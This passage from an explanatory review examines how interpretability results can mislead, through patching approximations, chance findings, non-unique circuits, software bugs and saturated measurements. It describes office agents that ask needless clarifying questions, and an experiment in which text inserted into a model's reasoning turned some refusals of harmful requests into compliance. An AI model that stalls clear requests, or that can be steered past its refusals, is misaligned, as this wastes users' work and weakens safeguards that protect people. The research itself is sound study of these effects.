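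DAS often used the planted pathways as shortcuts. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed single neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalising DAS for unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

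These figures come from models with a planted shortcut, so they don't show how often models have one anyway. Liu and Chen therefore also tested the original models. Patches of the whole activation never depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, and with each of the other standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful patches did. This is reassuring about pathways that use out-of-range neurons. But when Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons and at most 2.6% of the cases with unusual combinations. Unusual combinations could therefore be common in ordinary patching experiments without this test detecting them.

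Liu and Chen ran an experiment that bears on the dispute between Makelov and Wu. They barred DAS from using the best direction it had found and the direction in which the site's activations varied most. If the model kept the feature in only those two directions, DAS should have failed or found a shortcut. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that such directions can reflect real structure, since the model may spread a feature over many directions.

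In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement did depend on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these only candidates for natural examples of what Makelov and colleagues described. Nobody knows the true mechanism in this model, and self-repair in later layers could have distorted the measurement.

### Estimating a patch from gradients

Some patching results mislead because they are estimates of patches that were never run. Exact patching needs a separate run for every site and every prompt, which takes a lot of compute for a model with thousands of components. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects on a prompt from one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training.

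Let *a* be the activation at a site, δ the change that the patch would make to it, and M the output measure, such as the logit difference. The exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the first-order estimate is

estimate = ∇M · δ

The gradient ∇M describes how fast the output measure changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate stays the same over the whole patch, so that the output responds in a straight line. When the response curves, the error is

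exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes, and δᵀHδ is the curvature along the path of the patch. This curvature also matters for exact patches. A component's patching effect includes its interactions with the rest of the model, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that these interactions are negligible where the response is almost linear.

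Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turned the error term into a warning score by comparing it with the estimate:

score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

The estimate is probably sound when the score is near 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate when the score is near 1. If the estimate is 0.4 and δᵀHδ is −0.6, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Adding the error term gives a corrected estimate of 0.4 + ½ × (−0.6) = 0.1, a quarter of the original. If δᵀHδ were −1.0, the score would be 1.25 and the corrected estimate −0.1, so a component that seemed to support the answer would appear to oppose it.

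### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching arises after the patched component, as the change passes through the rest of the network. Earlier attempts to improve the method had focused on curvature at the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without correction.

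The curvature that matters can be computed without building the whole of H, at the cost of one more backward pass. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
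| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The first row is an 82% reduction in error, the largest on this model. On factual recall, the same model's error fell by only 8%, and the corrected estimates were still wrong by nearly half the range. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. The patch there was so large that the curvature at its starting point poorly predicted the rest of the path, and the correction needed at least three steps to work.

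The warning score is better for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which to reject. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so rejecting all of them would discard many good estimates.

Without the score, a researcher using attribution patching could miss head 4.11 in GPT-2, which belongs to the indirect-object circuit. Exact patching ranked the head 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head's score of 1.32 indicated the problem, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

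### Using a few exact patches

Running some of the patches exactly can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to the estimates for the rest. If the sampled errors were −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, every remaining estimate would fall by 0.2. They then use their remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this method gave 17% to 26% less error than using all the exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

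Attribution patching's errors also recur across prompts. If it underestimates a head's effect on one factual prompt, it tends to underestimate that head's effect on others, so averaging over thousands of prompts does not remove the error. Zhang and colleagues measured each head's typical error on a separate set of prompts and added it to the head's average estimate. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%, without running exact patches on the prompts under study.

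## Could the finding be an accident, or one of many explanations that fit?

A researcher who tests hundreds of heads and layers will usually find a few that stand out by chance, even if each patch is exact and the prompts are well chosen. A result that isn't due to chance may still fit several incompatible accounts of the model. Collecting more data makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish between accounts that predict the same data.

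### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, the neuroscientists Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional scenes. The analysis tested a great many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty comes out positive by chance.

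*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a counterpart in a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. At each layer, they looked for correlations between a sentence's sentiment (positive or negative) and the main axes along which the activations varied. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

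Each correlation was weak, and the researchers expect a correction for the number of tests to remove them. The probe's success on a random network is less likely to be luck. The network scrambles its input but still passes on which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" predict sentiment, so the probe would still succeed with more reviews. A similar score on the trained BERT would therefore not show that training had taught it to represent sentiment.

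### Comparing a result with null models

The remedy is to run the same analysis on null models, which are known to lack the claimed mechanism. The researcher builds B of them, for example by giving the network new random weights B times, and counts how many produce a result at least as large as the real one:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large) / (B + 1)

Suppose there are B = 19 random networks and a probe on the trained network scores 85%. If no random network reaches 85%, p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one does, p = 2/20 = 0.10. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in twenty. The test is valid even with few random networks, but using more allows a smaller p. With 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

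The researchers applied this test to the trained BERT, using 100 random networks and 1,000 film-review sentences. The probe beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The test measures what training added, so the other layers failed it even though they contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

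### What each null model can rule out

Null models differ in what they leave intact, so each one answers a different question.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the texts | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| All weights random | The architecture | Did training contribute to the result? |
| Random layers after trained word vectors | The architecture and the word vectors | Did the layers add to what the word vectors held? |
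| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular axes, such as single neurons? |
| Partly trained network | The architecture and early learning | Did the result appear only later in training? |

Control tasks for probes, described earlier, are a variant of shuffled labels. A null model can be useless for a given claim. For example, rotating the activations barely affects a linear probe, which can learn rotated weights, but it is a sensible check on a claim that one neuron represents one concept.

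An experiment on geography shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Researchers probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, much better than guessing, without any contribution from the model's layers. When the researchers kept the word vectors but randomised everything after them, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than this baseline, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. So the layers add spatial information, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

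Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights is a weak test, because the two differ in nearly everything they represent, including grammar, topic and tone. If a probe for harmful requests does better on the trained network than on 100 random ones, training made the label easier to read, but the probe may still be detecting the topic. A stronger comparison would keep the model's knowledge of topics and remove only the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but it is much harder to build than a random network.

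### The null has to search as widely as the researcher

Suppose a researcher probes thirty layers and reports the best score. If a random network has a 5% chance of matching that score at any one layer, its chance of matching it somewhere is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

This assumes the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. A fair test compares the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. For each null model, the researcher has to use the same procedure to redo every choice they made by looking at the results, such as the layer, the probe settings or the members of a circuit.

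The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had any effect, testing each at 5% would still produce about seven false positives. The corrected threshold is 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Getting a p-value that small with the formula above would take 2,879 null models. Comparing the strongest head with the strongest head in each null model also accounts for testing all 144 heads, and it takes only 19 null models.

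Neither method can correct for a search that nobody recorded. If the researcher tried four sets of prompts and kept the one with the clearest effect, testing a null model only on that set doesn't account for the selection, and the p-value will be too small.

### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Even when an effect is real, a different sample of prompts may lead a researcher to a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how much circuits found with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) vary. This method extends attribution patching to the connections between components. It averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts, which accounts for curvature better than a single gradient does. It then averages each connection's estimated effect over all prompts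 and builds the circuit from the most important connections.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to simulate new samples. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset to make a new one of the same size, in which some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They did this 100 times and reran the whole circuit search each time. In other experiments, they paraphrased the prompts, varied the noise in the corrupted prompts or changed how they averaged the effects. The experiments covered three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

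Part of the instability would remain even if patching effects were never approximated. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact patching effect of every connection on every prompt and found that it varied widely between prompts. In an invented example, connection A has an effect of 0.6 on half of all prompts and none on the rest, while connection B has an effect of 0.3 on every prompt, so both average 0.3. If the circuit includes every connection that averages at least 0.28 over 20 random prompts, B is always in it, but A is missing about 41% of the time because modest variation in its average can put it below the cutoff.

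It therefore helps to report how often each connection appeared across the 100 searches. One that appeared 98 times is a much safer finding than one that appeared 55 times, even if a single search would list both. But the bootstrap only reuses prompts the researcher already has, so it can't show what would happen with kinds of prompts missing from the dataset.

### Testing a proposed circuit

Another approach is to take a circuit that someone has already proposed and test whether it behaves as a circuit should. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests:

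- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. To find out how much a useless connection matters, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured what happened when they cut an added connection.

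They tested four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers, and two that programmers had written directly into a model's weights.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
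| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test is weaker evidence against a circuit than it seems, because the test counts how often the circuit does worse but not by how much. A circuit that was very slightly worse on every prompt would fail. Shi and colleagues also found that the four circuits were far from random selections of connections. Some were larger than they needed to be, and removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference.

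Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against this, so a pass means only that the test found no fault. Faults are harder to detect with fewer prompts, so a faulty circuit is more likely to pass.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The researcher first declares a population of prompts, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and the method then puts an interval around the average score for those populations.

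If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, a simple interval extends this far on either side of the measured average:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, the formula gives an interval that extends 0.030 either way. To allow for checking the results after every run, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over all values of n. The interval then extends 0.070 either way, more than twice as far.

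A better method is to imagine a gambler betting against each possible value of the average. We rule out any value against which the gambler would have multiplied their money by twenty (1/δ), since that would rarely happen if the value were correct. When scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly, which makes the interval narrower. For circuits on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this method narrowed the interval from ±0.070 to about ±0.005.

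In that experiment, restoring 13 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the clean logit difference, counting any patch that overshot the clean result as 100%. 357 runs were enough to guarantee at least 95%. If the researcher had picked this circuit as the best of K candidates, the permitted error for each candidate would have to shrink to δ/K.

The guarantee also depends on which interventions were declared. Asiaee compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it. The two agreed on 99% of tests when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct because they describe different populations of interventions.

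Restoring only three heads recovered 96.4% of the logit difference, and 840 runs were enough to guarantee at least 95%. The three-head circuit therefore has the same certificate as the 13-head circuit. Asiaee states that the method estimates a score reliably but doesn't establish that the explanation captures the model's causal structure.

### When several explanations fit exactly

The smallest example of this problem, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output is still correct.

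| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) reproduce the output perfectly, so testing more of these inputs can't identify the right one. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the right one, which has both components, and leaves a tie between A and B. No other rule of simplicity can break the tie, because the two components are exactly alike. The researcher can identify the right circuit by setting A or B by hand, since only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

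Trained networks can have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks to compute logical functions of true-or-false inputs, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the search found several circuits that reproduced a network without error, several readings of what a single circuit computed, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of explanations grew steeply with network size. Many incompatible circuits remained even when circuits were required to be both accurate and small.

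Those algorithms came from an approach called causal abstraction. The researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and checks that swapping activations changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the variables would change the algorithm's. DAS, described in the previous section, is a version that uses a linear mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is flexible enough, researchers can fit such explanations even to random networks.

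Since activations usually determine the whole prompt, a flexible mapping can in principle calculate the algorithm's variables itself, much as a large non-linear probe can memorise its labels. Fitting the same mapping to random networks would reveal this. Allowing only linear mappings reduces the problem, but then the explanation depends on the assumption that the network stores the variables linearly.

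### Different circuits, one mechanism

Many different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Given a sequence of unrelated words such as "A B C D", then some filler, then "A B C", the model should continue with "D". They sorted the words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. For each of these five conditions, they ran three separate circuit searches in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

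In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so the models may seem to copy rare and common words differently. The low overlap within a band matters as much as the gap, because it means that two searches for the same circuit disagreed about most of the connections.

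Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those selected in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. So the connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. In the four larger models, the connections selected in at least three conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared connections lacked.

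The search method explains much of this. ACDC (automated circuit discovery) tests each connection in turn and removes it if doing so barely changes the output. If two connections can substitute for each other, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the other because the output now depends on it. A slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

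A test that finds no difference is only convincing if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same analysis found that connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

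However, the circuits for the copying task were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of what the others use. That is plausible, but a researcher who searched only on common words would still have found a worse circuit. ACDC also keeps or removes a connection at every token position at once, so it could miss differences in which positions the model uses that connection at.

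The way researchers score a circuit can hide such differences. When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the search rejected. This method raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, which made a very incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

Researchers can also mistake several mechanisms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that examples of one task can rely on different mechanisms, which the usual search merges into a single circuit. A list of connections is therefore weak evidence of whether mechanisms are the same or different. To decide whether two circuits reflect different mechanisms, the researcher has to run each circuit on the other's prompts.

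### How much uniqueness does a claim need?

One reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues define identifiability relative to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. If the evidence establishes which class is correct, we can safely make any claim that is true of every hypothesis in it, even if we don't know which hypothesis is correct.

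In the standard account of copying, previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use this record to find the earlier match and copy what followed it. In the copying experiment, between 85% and 100% of these heads belonged to the core that all five conditions shared. The circuits differ too much to support a claim about the exact list of connections, but they still support the claim that Pythia copies words by this two-step method.

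The reply works only if the researcher says which explanations belong to the class. In the two-component network, the correct claim is "A or B alone is enough to produce the output," rather than "the circuit is A." Without naming the alternatives, a researcher could use "up to equivalence" to defend almost any explanation that happened to fit.

The class also has to be narrow enough for the intended use. Either small circuit is enough to predict the two-component network's output, but removing only A won't stop the network from producing a 1, because B still works. Similarly, a team that removes one route to a harmful behaviour without checking for others may not have prevented the behaviour.

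Further experiments can narrow the class of explanations that fit only if they separate things that previously changed together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always vary together. A method trained on it can recover only a mixture of the two, and more data of the same kind won't help. For refusal, the researcher would need harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. In a network with two components, a researcher can easily see which intervention will separate the explanations, but in a large model, a backup route may be active only on certain prompts, and nobody has a general method for finding the intervention that would reveal it.

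## Is a null or strange result caused by the tool or by the model?

When a probe or a patch finds nothing, the model may lack what the researcher was looking for, or the experiment may be unable to detect it. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, gave seven open models questions followed by a right or a wrong answer, and trained probes on the activations to tell which kind the model had just read. Accuracy peaked between 74% and 85% in six of the models, but stayed at 50%, which is chance, in Qwen2 1.5B.

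Small model size probably doesn't explain this result, since Llama 3.2 1B is smaller and reached 74%. Marín suspects the software. Qwen2's tokenizer splits some of the answers into several tokens, so the code read activations from the middle of an answer. No error message appeared, and the result would also have been 50% if the information were really absent from the model.

### Bugs that leave a plausible number

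In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) list the bugs in their own code. The models they studied acted as simple office agents and often asked a clarifying question when the request was already clear. They looked for the activations behind this behavior and then tried to remove it through training.

| Bug | How they found it | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis library's copy of OLMo-3 lacked an attention weight | Different prompts gave identical activations at the last token | Probes and patches on meaningless activations |
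| Replies ran on past the end of the model's turn, so "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user" | The unedited model did worse in the evaluation than in the original recordings | Every edited model would look better by comparison |
| A sparse autoencoder received activations in a form it had not been trained on | A reconstruction error of 8.65 led them to check the code | Never measured |
| A model stayed on the slower processor | An automatic check at loading | A slow run |
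| The unedited model stayed in memory during later tests | The largest model ran out of memory | A failed run |

The two memory and processor bugs only delayed the work. The missing weight and the run-on replies would have led to false conclusions, because neither stopped the program. With the weight restored, OLMo-3 produced one of the study's positive results, in which changing the activation along a single direction turned 72% of its unnecessary questions into actions. After the researchers fixed the run-on replies, the unedited models behaved as they had in the original recordings, to within 8 percentage points, in all 13 evaluations.

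The researchers found the autoencoder bug partly by luck. A high reconstruction error led them to read the code, but fixing the bug they found there only lowered the error from 8.65 to 8.58. The error stayed high because the measure was unsuitable. It divided by the variation between prompts, which was small because the prompts came in nearly identical pairs.

The OLMo-3 bug comes from a common choice in research software, which *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes. Some libraries rewrite every model in one standard format. This makes the models easy to work with, but each copy has to be written by hand and may differ from the original. Other libraries use the original code, whose names and outputs vary between models and can change without warning.

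One such change came with version 4.54 of transformers, the library most researchers use to load open models. The layers of Qwen and Llama models, which had returned a container with the activations as its first item, began returning the activations directly. Code that still took the first item would get the activations for only the first prompt in a batch. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

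Dumas's library, nnterp, uses the original models but gives their parts standard names. It runs four tests whenever it loads a model:

- the activations have the expected shape
- each set of attention weights sums to 1
- an intervention changes the output
- skipping layers leaves the order of cause and effect in the network intact

These tests detected the change in transformers on the day it came out. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that they can miss subtler bugs.

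Researchers usually read and change activations with hooks, which are small functions that run whenever a chosen layer runs. Marín found that hooks can interfere with each other. Asking recent versions of transformers to return every layer's activations installs extra hooks, which can call the researcher's own hooks in a loop. Sometimes the program stopped, and sometimes it kept running and returned NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid value. Checking whether NaN is greater than a number always gives false, so a program that counts how often a patch raises a logit would report zero.

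A hook also keeps running while the model generates its reply. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) had to make the patching hook skip newly generated tokens, because it would otherwise have overwritten each new token's activation with one saved from the prompt.

### Probing one vector and editing another

A probing result and an intervention can support each other only if they concern the same activation. Jiang shows that this is easy to get wrong in Mamba, where each layer returns its new output and, separately, the residual stream from before that output is added. The residual stream after the layer is the sum of the two, so code that saves only the second vector records the residual stream one layer too early.

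In one Mamba model, the saved vector differed from the true vector by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. A researcher who probed one vector and deleted a direction from the other would be comparing different quantities, and the error would be largest in the late layers, where probes often do best. The Pythia models have a similar problem, because the last activation the software lists has already passed through a final normalisation step. Jiang avoids both problems by using the same code to read and change the activation.

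An experiment can use the right activation but the wrong direction. Researchers often rescale the numbers in an activation to have the same spread before they train a probe. To use the probe's direction in the model, they divide each weight by the original spread. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 1 to each of two numbers, one with a spread of 10 and the other with a spread of 0.1. The converted weights are 0.1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the number that barely changes. Deleting this direction will do little, whether or not the model uses the property the probe detects.

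This is why the tiny loss from deleting the parity direction in pretrained Mamba was uninformative. Jiang now disregards single-direction deletions unless the activations vary at least three times as much along the probe's direction as along a random one.

### Faults in the measurement

Software can work as its author intended and still give a misleading result if the measurement cannot detect what it is supposed to detect. Reblitz-Richardson documents six failures of this kind, all from one research programme on refusal and moral judgement in four open models. Each failure appeared in only one or two of the models. The list also leaves out any failures that nobody noticed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they occur.

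One experiment tested whether the refusal direction lies inside a three-dimensional subspace of moral directions. The score is the length of the refusal direction's projection onto that subspace, after the direction is scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means the direction lies entirely inside the subspace, and 0 means it is at right angles to it.

The positive control used moral directions, which ought to score high. Reblitz-Richardson left out each direction in turn and measured how much of it lay in the subspace formed by the others. At the last token before OLMo-3-7B's reply, the scores were 0.40 to 0.47, below the null model's 95th percentile of 0.557. The null model was a set of random directions that varied in the same way as the activations. The test could not reliably recognise even a moral direction at this site, so a low score for refusal would not have been good evidence that refusal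 has nothing to do with morality.

The cause was that the activations at this token vary along very few axes. The participation ratio estimates the number of axes in use:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one of the main axes. If the activations vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 10. At this token it was 14.7, although the activation contains thousands of numbers. In a space with D equally used dimensions, a random direction typically scores about √(3/D) for a three-dimensional subspace. That score is 0.03 with 4,096 dimensions but 0.45 with 14.7, so unrelated directions overlap heavily when the activations vary along so few axes.

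The ratio was between 40 and 63 at the tokens of the request, so researchers can run the test there instead. A low ratio is a reason to check the positive control, but it does not prove that the tool caused the result. GPT-OSS-20B had an equally narrow space before its reply, yet its moral directions still scored above the random ones (0.53 against 0.48).

The random directions can also cause problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate of the activation accounted for 59% of the variation. Random directions drawn to match the activations nearly all pointed along that coordinate, which raised the 95th percentile to 0.92, a level almost nothing could have exceeded. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread usually fixes this, though it may also remove real structure.

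### Parts that add up to three times the whole

Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, the components' contributions along any direction must sum to the total. Reblitz-Richardson used this to work out which components of OLMo-3-7B write the refusal direction, but the measured contributions summed to 3.05 times the total.

OLMo-3 normalises the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, but the calculation had used the outputs before normalisation. Llama and Qwen normalise the input to each block instead, so the same calculation gives a sum of about 1 for them. With the normalisation included, the sum for OLMo-3 was 0.9999.

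The mistake also distorted the relative contributions. Correcting it raised the MLP blocks' share from 0.23 to 0.384. The original check only required the sum to be at least 0.90, so a sum of 3.05 passed. The check now also rejects sums above 1.10.

### Outcomes that have no room to move

In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests with different moral content and measured the change in refusal. In OLMo-3, the change was a consistent −0.083. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was positive for some pairs and negative for others, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31, which made the patch look broken.

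The same patch, however, shifted Llama's moral judgements consistently, so it was working. Llama already refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests, so the patch could hardly increase refusal. The results also became more scattered as the requests became more severe, which fits this explanation. The remedy was to patch in the other direction, removing harmful content, so that refusal had room to fall.

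Saturation can also make it look as if a model can be influenced in only one direction. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Reblitz-Richardson inserted text at the start of that reasoning. Text suggesting that the request was harmful made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests, but text suggesting that it was harmless didn't make the model comply with any of the 7 harmful ones. The inserted text seemed to influence the model only towards refusal.

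But the model had always refused those harmful requests, whereas it had not been as firm about the harmless ones. The result also looked more precise than it was. The bootstrap interval had zero width because resampling seven failures always gives seven failures. The rule of three is a better guide. After no successes in *n* attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.43 here. When the inserted texts ranged from weak to strong, the strongest turned 6 out of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 out of 10 in a repeat.

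### Comparing models at the same stage

A patch can also come too late to have an effect. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly refusal responded to adding harmful content and to removing it, with a positive score meaning that adding had the larger effect. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo-3 scored −0.20. The difference of 1.03 (calculated before rounding) was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.61, and suggested that Llama's refusals, once triggered, are unusually hard to reverse.

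Patching Llama to remove harmful content reduced refusal consistently at layers 8, 12 and 14, but had almost no effect at layer 16. Llama's response was apparently already settled by then, while OLMo-3's was not. At layer 12, where both models still responded to patching, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, and the difference shrank to 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for that figure, so it is unclear whether any real difference remains.

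To compare models fairly, a researcher first has to find where in each model the patch still has an effect. Using the same layer number, or the same fraction of the network's depth, is not enough. In the five models that Zavattari and colleagues studied, the site where one direction controlled the choice between asking and acting ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the network. A patch at 70% would come before that site in some models and after it in others.

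### Models with known circuits

A more demanding positive control is a whole model whose circuit the researcher already knows. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 such models. All but one were built starting with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Tracr's models have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, which makes them a poor stand-in for trained models.

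Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to use the same circuits:

1. They matched each component of the Tracr model to a component of the new one.
2. They patched matching components in both models and trained the new model to give the same output as the Tracr model.
3. They also patched the new model's spare components, which had no match, and penalised any change in the output.

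Without the last step, spare components ended up influencing the answers, so the intended circuit was not the whole circuit.

They then tested how well automatic methods recovered the known connections. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages several gradients. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly. In earlier comparisons, which used circuits that people had found by hand, ACDC had seemed no better than one of the methods it beat in this test.

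Gupta and colleagues probably go too far in calling the benchmark a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on these small models will not work on large ones. They found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they trained the models to match the circuits perfectly. Attribution patching relies on gradients, so it may have failed because of how they trained the models. Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence about large models, since each benchmark model is tiny and performs a single task.

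The known circuits are also correct only for some kinds of ablation. Training allowed a component outside the circuit to add the same constant to every output. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt, or with an average, keeps the constant. Setting the activation to zero removes the constant and changes the output, so the component seems to matter. Gupta and colleagues found such effects under zero ablation and acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true.

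The same problem probably explains part of a result that Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They tested the score that researchers use to choose between circuits, which measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced. They made altered versions, of the same size, of ten InterpBench circuits and four circuits that earlier researchers had found in pretrained models. On one InterpBench task with zero ablation, the score ranked the altered circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit's agreement with the full model's answers on new prompts was 61 percentage points lower on average. When they used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the altered circuit ranked higher in only 1.1% of comparisons.

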